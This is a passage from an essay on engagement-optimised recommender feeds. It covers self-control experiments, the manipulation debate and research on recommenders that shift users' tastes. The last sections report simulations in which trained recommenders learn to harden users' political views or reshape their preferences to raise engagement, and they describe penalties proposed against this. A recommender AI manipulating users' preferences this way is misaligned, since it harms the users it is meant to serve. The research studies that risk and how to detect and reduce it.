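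Setting a limit is also a choice, and so is paying to keep it. If choices reveal preferences, these people wanted to watch less at noon and more in the evening. Their behaviour alone doesn't show which choice to trust. However, they were willing to pay only about 20 cents a day, which suggests that many of them regarded the problem as a nuisance rather than a serious threat to how they lived.

The study also tested for habit, and found that using the apps less made people want them less. Members of another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

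The best-known figure from the study combines these two effects. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day directly. But someone who watches less today will also want to watch less tomorrow, and the reduction builds on itself. When the authors put both effects into an economic model, they estimated that people with no self-control problems would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%. The 22 minutes is a measurement, whereas the 48 depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade. (The authors report that other assumptions mostly gave larger figures.)

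If the estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the time people spent on these apps was time they would still choose to spend on reflection. That supports much of the revealed-preference view. But the gap between what people do and what they want varies widely. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that adds up minutes gives the most weight to the people whose minutes are the least reliable guide to what they want.

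People also predicted their own use fairly accurately. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, control group participants underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about six minutes a day, or 4%. Feed B, which works only by surprise, is therefore a poor model of ordinary overuse. The third row of the earlier table fits better. In that case, the user expects to stay too long but opens the app anyway, because the visit is still worth it on the whole.

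The brief values the overuse at about $4.62 per person every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users. This is well below even the low estimate of what a single platform is worth to its users. On these figures, people are much better off with social media than without it, and would be somewhat better off still if they could use it as they intended.

The experiment is limited as evidence about recommenders. The authors did not vary the ranking of any feed, and the apps studied included web browsers, which don't rank anything, so the 31% is not an estimate of the effect of engagement-based ranking. The study took place early in the pandemic, before short video had spread to most platforms. Its participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, and the surveys led them step by step through choosing limits. The authors expect that just offering the feature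 would have had a smaller effect. However, the estimate rose when they reweighted the sample to look more like the American population.

These results also weaken the charge that critics are paternalistic, because users in this experiment set their own limits a day in advance. Critics who want to help users keep to those limits aren't overriding their judgement. The charge would be fair against a rule that cut everyone's use by a third, since many people were content with the time they spent.

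### Staying because everyone else has stayed

Estimates of what a platform is worth to its users are usually based on how much a person would have to be paid to give it up, assuming everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that assumption, in an experiment that gave more than 1,000 American college students real incentives to report truthfully how much they valued TikTok and Instagram.

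The students valued their accounts as long as others kept theirs, and almost all the users would have paid for access as things stood, according to Brookings (2026). But Bursztyn and colleagues report that on average they would also have paid to have the platform deactivated for four weeks for everyone on their campus, including themselves. According to an online summary of one draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok on their own and $47 to give up Instagram. They would have paid $28 for everyone to be off TikTok and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

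The average user was $28 worse off with TikTok on campus than with nobody on it, and would have been another $59 worse off if she alone had left. Together, these figures imply that being the only one without TikTok was $87 worse for her than a campus with no TikTok at all. By this calculation, the $59 measures how much she would mind being left out, though it looks like the value of the product.

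The share of users who would be better off without the platform varies slightly between drafts. The same summary gives 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users, while the newsletter article *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60% and 46%. On either figure, about half of the Instagram users in the study were better off with it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls the situation a product market trap, in which many people feel pressure to use something because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist.

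People who dislike a service can leave, but they can't take their friends with them. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) finds that people value other social apps much more if a ban removes everyone from TikTok at once than if they leave it by themselves, so a rival app is a real option mainly when other people move too.

Each student did want to be on TikTok, given that everyone else was, and her engagement correctly reflected that. But it could not show that she would have preferred a different situation for all of them. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal this preference either, because both test groups live in a world where everyone has the app.

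The finding applies to the platforms as a whole and is weak evidence about how they rank videos. An app that sorted posts by date could trap people in the same way. College students on one campus also see their friends more often than most adults do, so the pressure on them is probably stronger than usual. Some may also have offered to pay because they thought it would be good for others, for instance if their friends were hard to talk to while on their phones.

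### Videos that people put up with

People also sit through individual videos they don't want. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "tolerance" to describe what happens when someone opens a video out of curiosity, realises she isn't interested, and keeps watching for a while anyway. Most systems record this as a click and count it as a success.

Two surveys of visitors to a large Chinese website for software developers received 5,556 and 2,879 usable responses. In the second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a long while on a recommendation and then found it didn't interest them. About 70% said they would stop using a platform if this kept happening. These answers are weak evidence by themselves, because developers are an unusual group, the questions were rather leading, and people often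 threaten to leave services that they go on using.

The experiment that followed is more convincing. On a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users, the researchers changed how the ranking model learned from clicks. Previously, any click had counted as a sign of interest. In the experiment, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than she usually did. Clicks followed by less viewing counted either as weak signs of interest or as signs of no interest. Each test group had 80,000 users, and the tests ran for seven days.

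In two tests of a change to the ranking, the share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.67% and 0.36%, while the time people spent watching fell. A company that judged its ranking by viewing time would have rejected the change, although some of the lost viewing time had apparently been worth little to users.

Zou and colleagues inferred tolerance from below-average viewing rather than observing it directly. But every user watches some videos for less time than their average, often because they got what they needed in the first ten seconds, so the label must have included many harmless clicks as well as regretted ones. The experiment still supports the narrow conclusion that a click followed by a short look is weaker evidence of interest than platforms had assumed. Defenders of engagement can accept this, because the remedy was to interpret behaviour more carefully.

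### Are stated preferences any better?

Much of the case against engagement relies on what people say they want, which isn't always what they actually want. A woman may say in a survey that she wants more documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them, and then be annoyed when her feed fills up with them. Other answers are meant to please the researcher or to avoid looking bad. Few people will tell a stranger that they enjoy watching their political opponents being humiliated.

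The Twitter study offers some evidence that participants answered honestly rather than to make a good impression. They mainly rejected tweets that were hostile towards their own side, and the feeds built from their answers had about as much hostility towards their opponents as before. If they had been trying to look respectable, they would probably have rejected hostile tweets of every kind.

Allcott and colleagues considered the same worry about their time limits, because other researchers had found that people sometimes sign up for such commitments to please the experimenter or by mistake. They gave three reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Their participants kept the limits in place for twelve weeks, whereas the earlier finding came from a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. A separate method, based on how people valued payments for using their phones less, suggested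 even larger self-control problems. People who used the limits also tended to report more trouble with their phones.

An aspirational answer can still be true. The woman who says she wishes she watched documentaries does have that wish, and on Frankfurt's account such wishes are central to autonomy. Her answer is a poor prediction of what she will enjoy tonight, but it may accurately describe what she wants to want. A company should still be careful about treating it as an instruction, since she may want to change her habits slowly or may only like the idea of watching documentaries.

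So the reply largely succeeds against proposals to replace behaviour with survey answers and treat those answers as the truth. It is much weaker against the evidence from the time limits, because there people acted on what they said and kept doing so for weeks.

### What regret can prove

People regret many things they chose freely. Someone who takes a chance on a two-hour film and is disappointed will wish she had skipped it, but nothing compelled her to watch it. Much of what Zou and colleagues call tolerance is probably like this, since nobody can know whether a video is any good before watching some of it. Timing also biases regret. In the morning, a person is still tired but the pleasure is over, so she isn't a neutral judge of whether the evening was worth it.

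Even real overuse can be a price worth paying. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, content that is harder to stop watching is also somewhat better. Take the starting point of the earlier table, and suppose that each video's value rises from 3 towards 4 as its moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. The user then does best when p is about 0.68. At that point she watches roughly two videos per session that she would rather have skipped, but her net value is 24.7 instead of 20. A company that tried to eliminate her regret would make her worse off. (If it maximised her engagement instead, she would watch about 40 videos and gain nothing.)

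This reply works well against surveys in which people say they regret the time they spend online or wish they spent less. Many teenagers, for example, wish they spent less time on social media, which shows that they are dissatisfied but not that they were unable to stop.

It works less well against the time limits, because people set those in advance, when they had nothing yet to regret. A defender can still ask whether people judge better when they plan than when they watch. Some people plan too strictly and would be happier if they relaxed. The measured benefits of using the apps less were modest. Access to the limits raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the payments raised it by 0.09. But participants reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, which matters for autonomy even if it hardly made them happier.

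### Does retention correct the errors?

Defenders of engagement metrics can concede that clicks and minutes mislead in the short run, but argue that a feed that wastes people's time will eventually lose them. A company that aims for retention should therefore learn to avoid such feeds without asking users what they want. The experiment on tolerated videos supports this, since people returned more often to the version that held them for less time. Kleinberg and colleagues also think that the number of people who open an app can provide information that session length doesn't. If fewer people open the app but those who remain stay longer, the content is probably becoming more moreish and less valuable.

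But in their model the threat of leaving protects the user only from a feed that is worse than nothing. She keeps coming as long as a visit is worth at least slightly more than staying away, so retention doesn't penalise a feed for being much worse than it could have been. In the earlier table, a company could cut her net value from 20 to 1 and still keep her, while nearly tripling the number of videos she watched.

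The protection was even weaker for the college students. They had reason to keep using the platform even if they would have been better off had it not existed, because leaving while others stayed would have made them even worse off.

Habit also makes engagement a less reliable sign of what users want. After people in the payment experiment used the apps less for three weeks, they continued to use them less. The reverse is presumably also true. If so, a feed that keeps people longer today will tend to bring them back tomorrow, whether or not they were glad they stayed.

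*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, provides a more direct test. The researchers surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries straight after recommending a video to them. They asked some users whether the video had been worth their time, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers already had a model that predicted from people's past behaviour whether they would come back the next day, and it was right 78% of the time. They then checked whether the survey answers improved its predictions.

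Adding users' answers about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%, but adding their answers about whether the video had been worth their time left it at 78%. This is some evidence against the view that retention measures satisfaction, which was how both Mike at Willow and Mark Zuckerberg thought of their metrics. If people came back mainly because their time had been well spent, their answers about this should have helped predict who came back.

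This finding isn't decisive, because each answer concerned a single video, and someone may have many reasons to open an app the next day. Answers about whether a video was worthwhile and about returning were also fairly closely correlated (0.63), so people were more inclined to return for the sort of thing they found worthwhile. The past behaviour in the model may already have captured most of what their satisfaction could predict. Bakhshi and colleagues looked only one day ahead in that analysis, and their test of a ranking that used predicted answers about returning lasted only fourteen days. They say their results don't establish whether users benefit in the long run.

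Retention seems to correct some of the errors that come from measuring clicks and time spent. It should detect clickbait and dull videos, since these give people a reason not to return. It is much less likely to detect a problem with a feed that people find fairly good, open out of habit and leave later than they meant to.

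## Is designing for attention a form of manipulation?

A company can keep people on its app longer than they intended and still have them return the next day. Critics often call this manipulation, which suggests that the company has wronged its users and not just served them badly. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation is influence by means other than giving reasons or using force. They disagree about what else it requires, and this affects whether some very common practices count as manipulation.

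Here are three examples of designing for attention. A woodworking channel uploads a video with two possible thumbnails, one of a finished chair and one of a man with his head in his hands beside a broken chair. The platform shows each to 10,000 people in an A/B test and keeps the second because it gets 600 clicks and the other gets 400. A social media app uses infinite scroll, so its feed never ends. A short-video app sends a notification at 10:40 pm to a woman who has resolved to stay off the app on weeknights. A model predicts a 12% chance that she will open it then, when she is tired, compared with 5% at 6:00 pm.

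### Three definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to work out what was affecting them. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable alternative.

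The notification fits this definition best. The woman sees the message but not why it arrived at 10:40. Infinite scroll fits badly, because anyone can see that the page keeps going. The three philosophers take a similar view of Uber's practice of queueing a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressured by it, but they know what is happening.

A thumbnail chosen because it beat another in a test is harder to classify. Most viewers know that thumbnails are there to attract clicks, but few know about the testing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked how much someone trying to influence others would have to disclose, for example whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. One reply is that people only need to understand roughly why something is there and how it works. By that standard the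 thumbnail is not covert, unless it shows something that does not happen in the video.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a man openly drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who knows she is under pressure still makes the decision herself, even if she makes it for bad reasons or out of weakness.

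Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it ends as soon as the target notices it. A company could then stop manipulating the woman by telling her why her notifications arrive when they do, even if she went on opening them. This seems the better of his two objections. It also matters in practice because governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies, and the hidden-influence view would let them treat education as a solution.

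Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, while disregarding whether that method reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this disregard "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because a manipulator may plan very carefully. A notification that a woman's sister has sent her a message shows her a reason to open the app. Whether it is manipulative under this definition depends on whether the company sent it to show her that reason, or would have sent it anyway because it gets people to come back.

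On this definition, all three practices are manipulative if the company chose them only for their effect on engagement. Klenk mentions something close to the thumbnail case, noting that competition for attention encourages people to pick a cruder or more controversial image without any sinister purpose. But the definition also covers a great deal of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. He thinks it is often permissible for parents to manipulate small children, for instance. So he can call a feed manipulative more easily than other philosophers can, but he needs a further argument to show that the company has done anything wrong.

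In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Temptation therefore counts as manipulation, even when the person being tempted is aware of it. So does conditioning, as in the story that B. F. Skinner's students got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

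For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on where the influencer thinks the ideal setting lies. He models this on lying, which is asserting what one believes to be false. Adding infinite scroll is manipulative if the designer wants to keep people scrolling after they would judge it best to stop, but not if the designer adds it because clicking through pages is a nuisance. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser is not manipulative, though the advertiser may be acting wrongly in some other way. The same would be true of Mike at Willow if he really believed that a listener who got hooked was getting what she wanted.

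### When the software finds the weakness

These definitions differ most over cases where no designer intended the effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of a recommender that maximises engagement by steering users into a long video series. People who have already watched six episodes may carry on because they don't want to have wasted the time, a mistake psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy. This can happen without any engineer planning it, because the software can come to recommend long series simply because people who start them tend to keep watching.

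The woman's notification could easily have come about in the same way. In this version, an engineer asked for the sending time that gets the most opens, and the model found 10:40. Nobody at the company knew that she was tired then or had made a resolution. The table compares this version with one in which a marketer picks the time because he knows both facts.

| Practice | Hidden influence | Intent to lead astray | Indifference to reasons |
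|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail that won an A/B test | Only if it misrepresents the video | Only if the person who posts it thinks it misleads | Manipulative, if clicks alone decided |
| Infinite scroll | Not manipulative, because users can see it | Depends on why the designer added it | Manipulative, if time spent alone decided |
| Notification timed by a marketer who knows she is weak then | Manipulative | Manipulative, if he thinks she has more reason to stay off the app | Manipulative |
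| Notification timed by software for the most opens | Not manipulative, if nobody meant to hide anything | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whether the missing intention could be attributed to the company, an employee or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to reveal them. There may be no employee who had the intention, because a company can produce a harm that no individual in it foresaw. Attributing the intention to the algorithm is at least as controversial as attributing it to the company. Graff concludes that an argument against harmful design should not depend on any of these claims.

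Klenk's later version avoids the problem by replacing intention with function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping people subscribed, whatever its designer had in mind. Similarly, YouTube's "watch next" system has a goal that doesn't require it to show people reasons for watching. Graff quotes a related proposal by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, who say that a feature's influence is manipulation only if the feature is there partly because it tends to have that influence. They added this condition to exclude accidental influence. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they describe a case in which someone accidentally sets off a man's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

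The timing of the notification meets their condition, because the software chose 10:40 as a time when a notification tends to get her to open the app. But her weakness at that hour may not be why the software chose it. Another user might have the same 12% chance of opening a notification at 10:40 because her shift has just ended and she is free to enjoy some videos. The software treats the two women alike because they look the same in the data. If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, the company may be manipulating one of them and not the other, without anyone there being able to tell which.

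Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it fits machines better. This is reasonable, but it would make the word less useful as an accusation. People resent manipulation largely because they assume that somebody was trying to take advantage of them, and a broader concept would not imply this.

### The defence of persuasive design

Fogg defends persuasive technology by counting only noncoercive attempts at voluntary change as persuasion. According to Seaver, he also emphasises how much good such techniques can do, and his lab's projects include health programmes on mobile phones and "peace innovation". Defenders can add that no design is neutral, since even a feed that stops after twenty videos encourages people to leave. If influence is unavoidable, the most anyone can ask of designers is that they aim at something worthwhile and leave people free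 to refuse.

In *Hooked*, Eyal defends habit-forming products. He argues that many people want habits they struggle to form alone, such as exercising or keeping in touch with relatives, and that a product can help by supplying a trigger and a reward. He uses the word "manipulation" neutrally and gives Weight Watchers as an example of manipulation that people willingly pay for. He says makers should ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves its users' lives. He calls a maker who can answer yes to both a facilitator, and one who must answer no to both a dealer. He later proposed a "regret test", which asks whether people would still do what the designer wants if they knew everything the designer knows, and whether they would regret it.

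Like Noggle's definition, the two questions in *Hooked* have the weakness of relying on the maker's own opinion. A founder who loves his app and thinks it improves lives will pass, whatever it does to other people. The regret test is more demanding and comes close to Christman's account of autonomy, which depends on whether a person would reject a desire if she understood how it arose. The woman's interest in chairs might well pass, while the notification at 10:40 probably would not. To apply the test, though, a company would have to tell its users what it knows and then ask them, and an A/B test on retention doesn't involve either step.

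Fogg's definition has a different gap, because it applies to attempts to change behaviour, and nobody attempted to make the woman break her resolution. The notification involved neither force nor trickery, but neither do most temptations. So the definition rules out the worst methods but barely addresses the ones that critics of feeds mainly complain about.

### Novels, television and feeds

Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and broadcasters put a teaser before the advertisements. Few people call this manipulation, and those who do rarely mind much. Some of the best-loved television also came from systematic research into holding attention. Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* (2000) describes how the makers of *Sesame Street* tested episodes by showing them to children beside a second screen of changing slides. A researcher recorded when the children looked away, and the producers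 reworked the parts that lost their attention. They made the programme captivating in order to teach preschool children letters and numbers.

Critics reply that a feed adapts to each user, whereas a cliffhanger is the same for every reader. But a good bookseller also adapts to her customers, and a recommendation that fits someone's interests gives them a better reason to accept it. Bonicalzi and colleagues raise the possibility that recommenders are just the online equivalent of word of mouth. Personalisation is more worrying when it tracks a person's weaknesses. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, saying that the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Optimising for engagement does not distinguish an interest in chairs from a weak moment late in the evening, because both can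 be used to increase engagement.

Feed software also runs experiments continuously. The *Sesame Street* researchers ran experiments too, but they watched the children and had to decide what to change and why. When software runs the experiment, it can exploit a weakness that no person has noticed, and nobody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Continuous testing also makes it harder to learn to resist. A reader who has seen enough cliffhangers can recognise one and put the book down. But if the woman learns to ignore one kind of notification, the software will detect the drop in her response rate and switch to another kind.

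Scale is the weakest of the three differences. Television has had enormous audiences for decades, and a trick doesn't become manipulative because a billion people see it. But scale affects how much the answer matters. One extra minute a day for each of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps daily adds up to 60 million hours a day. Scale also makes tiny effects worth pursuing, since a company can detect and profit from a change too small for any user to notice.

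These differences give critics a good case against the timed notification, which is personal, automatic and adaptive. The thumbnail is much closer to a magazine cover in these respects, because everyone sees the same picture and a newsagent could have run a similar test.

### Recommenders as traps

Seaver thinks that arguing over whether a technique is persuasion or coercion misses how most such techniques work. He came to this view after hearing talk of "hooking" users in his fieldwork, which led him to anthropologists' writing on animal traps. In a 1900 survey of the traps of indigenous Americans, the Smithsonian curator Otis Mason defined a trap as an invention for inducing animals to "commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". Mason's use of "commit" implies that the animal takes part in its own capture. In one of the traps he describes, a bear crouches between logs and pulls a trigger,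 which releases the weight above it. The hunter may be miles away, and the trap works only if the bear pulls the trigger. To build it, the hunter must know what bears eat, what they like and how they behave.

The anthropologist Alfred Gell extended the idea in 1996, describing traps as small tragedies in which the victim's own character causes its downfall. A curious chimpanzee tugs at a strange thread and releases a poisoned arrow, and a hippopotamus that feels safe because of its size walks under a spear. Gell thought that works of art capture people in a similar way, because their makers anticipate how viewers will think, and he called an art gallery a place of capture. Seaver concludes from both writers that capture is usually both physical and mental, and that most persuasive technologies fall in what he calls the "blurry middle" between persuasion and coercion.

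This is a problem for Fogg's defence. The woman opened the notification voluntarily, but that doesn't show it wasn't a trap, because the bear pulled the trigger voluntarily too. It is equally a problem for critics who say that feeds leave people no choice, because feeds rely on data about what users choose.

Seaver also extends the idea from single devices to whole environments. Hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes that guide animals towards their snares, so the animals live in a landscape that people have arranged. He calls infrastructure "a trap in slow motion". It gives the people inside it what they need to carry on living and acting, while limiting what they can do. Since recommendation now runs through so much of online culture, he doubts that anyone can live free of other people's designs, and he thinks that critics who promise an escape often share the behaviourist ideas of the designers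 they oppose. He advises recapturing the traps and turning them to new ends.

Seaver's argument explains how people can act voluntarily and still do exactly what a designer arranged. It also draws attention to purposes, which suits a case like *Sesame Street*. But Seaver does not explain which purposes are better. A public library and a slot machine both attract people and influence what they do next. If both are traps, we need some other standard, such as what their users would endorse on reflection, to say why one is worse.

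### Grounds for blame

Seaver's comparison with traps leaves room to blame the people who set them, even though blame can seem naive if every environment is a trap. He does warn against turning his account into a simple moral tale about wicked captors. But a hunter who sets a snare across a public footpath is responsible for the walker it catches, even if he meant to catch a deer and was asleep at the time. Software does much of the work of studying a feed's users, so the feed's makers may know very little about the people it catches. They still decide what it should try to catch, how freely it may adapt and whether anyone checks the results.

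Graff treats the wrong in designing for attention as negligence. He thinks an influence is wrong, at least if nothing outweighs this, when it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which wrongs them even if nobody can prove which of them it made ill, and even if the person who exposed them meant no harm. Graff thinks that feeds put two parts of autonomy at risk. They can lead people to act on things that aren't good reasons, such as false news, and they can draw people towards reasons that don't fit their own plans. He imagines a woman who means to spend her evenings learning French but keeps buying concert tickets because the app shows her an advertisement whenever she feels left out.

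This does not require identifying an intention, and it applies to the notification that the software timed. But it depends on the risk being substantial, and Graff offers his examples as illustrations, not as comprehensive evidence. The time-limit experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that the risk is real but varies widely from person to person. A company that has found the same among its own users can no longer say that it could not have known about the risk.

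In "Ethics of the Attention Economy" (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that companies have a duty not to addict their users, because doing so harms people in a way that is both exploitative and demeaning. They consider it worse in some respects than selling cigarettes, because a platform, unlike a cigarette, can use a person's own behaviour to make itself harder for her to stop using. The argument is strongest for people whose use is compulsive. It applies less to someone who scrolls for twenty minutes too long and is mildly annoyed with herself, and she may well be the more typical user.

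In "Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?" (2021), Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro draw on Kant to argue that people have a duty to protect their own capacity to set and pursue goals. Because smartphones threaten that capacity, they argue, people must be deliberate about how they use them. This is what Kant called an imperfect duty, which leaves people a good deal of freedom in how they fulfil it, so an evening of watching videos need not violate it.

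A duty to resist doesn't excuse whoever makes resisting difficult. This is a reply to the objection that such a duty blames the people the apps are designed to catch, which resembles Klenk's complaint that the hidden-influence view leaves it to targets to see through a trick. Aylsworth and Castro later argued that people also have a duty to support this kind of independence in others, which falls most clearly on parents and teachers and may extend to software developers. If it does, a developer who learns that a notification works mainly by drawing people back after they have resolved to stop has a reason to change it, even if nobody intended that effect.

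## Can a recommender change what people want?

A month after her evening with the chairs, the woman spends most of her time on the app watching people restore furniture, which she hardly ever did before. There are three possible explanations, and only the third is a preference shift. The feed may have learned a taste she already had, because she would always have loved these videos but had never come across one. It may have narrowed what she sees, so that she would enjoy cooking and jazz as much as ever but is seldom shown them. Or it may have changed her taste, so that she now wants chairs more, or jazz less, than she would have with a different feed.

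The app's records could look the same in all three cases. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on three articles about politics at their university. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same data on both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

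To find out what happened to the woman, somebody would have to put jazz back in her feed. If she returned to it right away, the feed had only narrowed what she saw. It is harder to tell whether the feed gave her a new taste or uncovered an old one. That would require showing the videos she now enjoys to similar people who had never seen any like them. If they enjoyed the videos at first sight as much as she does now, she probably had the taste all along.

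*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (David Holtz and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment on Spotify in which some listeners got podcast recommendations based on their own music history, and others got whatever was popular in their demographic group. The first group played about 29% more podcasts than the second, but the variety of what each person played was about 11.5% lower. The recommendations could account for that difference even if nobody's tastes had changed.

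### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose the woman watches 40% of the videos in a varied feed to the end. At first she would finish only 20% of chair videos, but after thirty of them she would be keen enough to finish 70%. Over 100 videos, the varied feed gets 40 completed views, while a feed of only chair videos gets 55, with 6 from the first thirty and 49 from the other seventy. A system that scores each video by her immediate response would never show her the first thirty, because she is less likely to finish each of them than a video from the varied feed. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total completed views, as some companies do for retention, could learn to show her those thirty because she would finish more videos afterwards.

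Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. For example, the service may have more videos of one kind, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A user whose choices are less random is also easier to please, because the system guesses wrong less often. Standard engagement metrics assign no value to the tastes themselves, so a system that overwrote someone's preferences would still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

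A recommender can change what people want without anyone intending it to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a gap between the goal engineers set and the means a system uses to reach it. Engineers tell a system to predict clicks accurately and expect it to do so by making better predictions, but it can also become more accurate if its users become more predictable. Individual users can change, or the hard-to-predict ones can leave, so the average taste of a service's users can shift even if no individual's taste does.

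The obvious precaution is to make the system short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from a user's future behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the system does not act on it, and they tested how easily a change in training could reveal it.

### Three simulations

Their simplest test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5, but a program that maximises only its current reward should defect. Programs trained in the ordinary way defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs began to cooperate,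 although each one's learning rule still counted only the current reward. Programs that happened to cooperate scored higher over time, so they were copied more often.

Companies may do something similar without meaning to. If a company's ranking model optimises only for the next video, but its managers run A/B tests for weeks and keep whichever version has the best retention, they are also selecting for long-run effects that the model is not optimised for.

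Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article on a topic always raises their interest in it, and that people use the service more when it shows them things they like. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs between separate copies of the simulated world, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

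Kasirzadeh and Evans study recommenders designed to plan ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences people's opinions as a means of increasing engagement. By their definition, a system does this if its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect what people want.

Their simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on studies that found that seeing a lot of opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

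The program learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her articles from the other side, which she rarely clicked on but which hardened her views. For the rest of the session it showed her what she now wanted. It used this strategy on four of the five types of user, but not on the centrist, because it didn't work on him. It also used the strategy on types of user that weren't in its training.

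A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. So tampering brought little or no extra engagement in this simulation, yet the program kept learning to do it when the researchers retrained it. This is worrying because it suggests that a system may tamper even when the company gains almost nothing. It also means that a company would probably lose little by forbidding this particular strategy, if it could detect it.

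### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies check for preference shifts before they release a new recommender. A company would first use its records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' tastes change, and then run the new recommender on simulated users. It would compare the simulated users' tastes with those that would result from "safe shifts", the researchers' term for changes the company has some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines, the user's initial tastes and the tastes she would have developed with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

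The company could also train the recommender to stay near these baselines, by maximising

E(current tastes) + ν₁ × E(initial tastes) + ν₂ × E(tastes after a random feed)

where each E is the value of the items a user chooses from her feed, judged by the tastes in brackets, and ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each baseline counts. If the feed has turned a jazz lover into someone who watches only chairs, her current tastes give it a high score, but her initial tastes give it a low one.

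The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually come to prefer what they expect the feed to offer. The table shows the average totals per session, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Value judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
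| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but only by changing people's preferences so much that their earlier selves would have found the feed worthless. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team, had already argued that short-sighted systems can also cause unwanted shifts, so shortening a system's planning horizon is at best a partial remedy.

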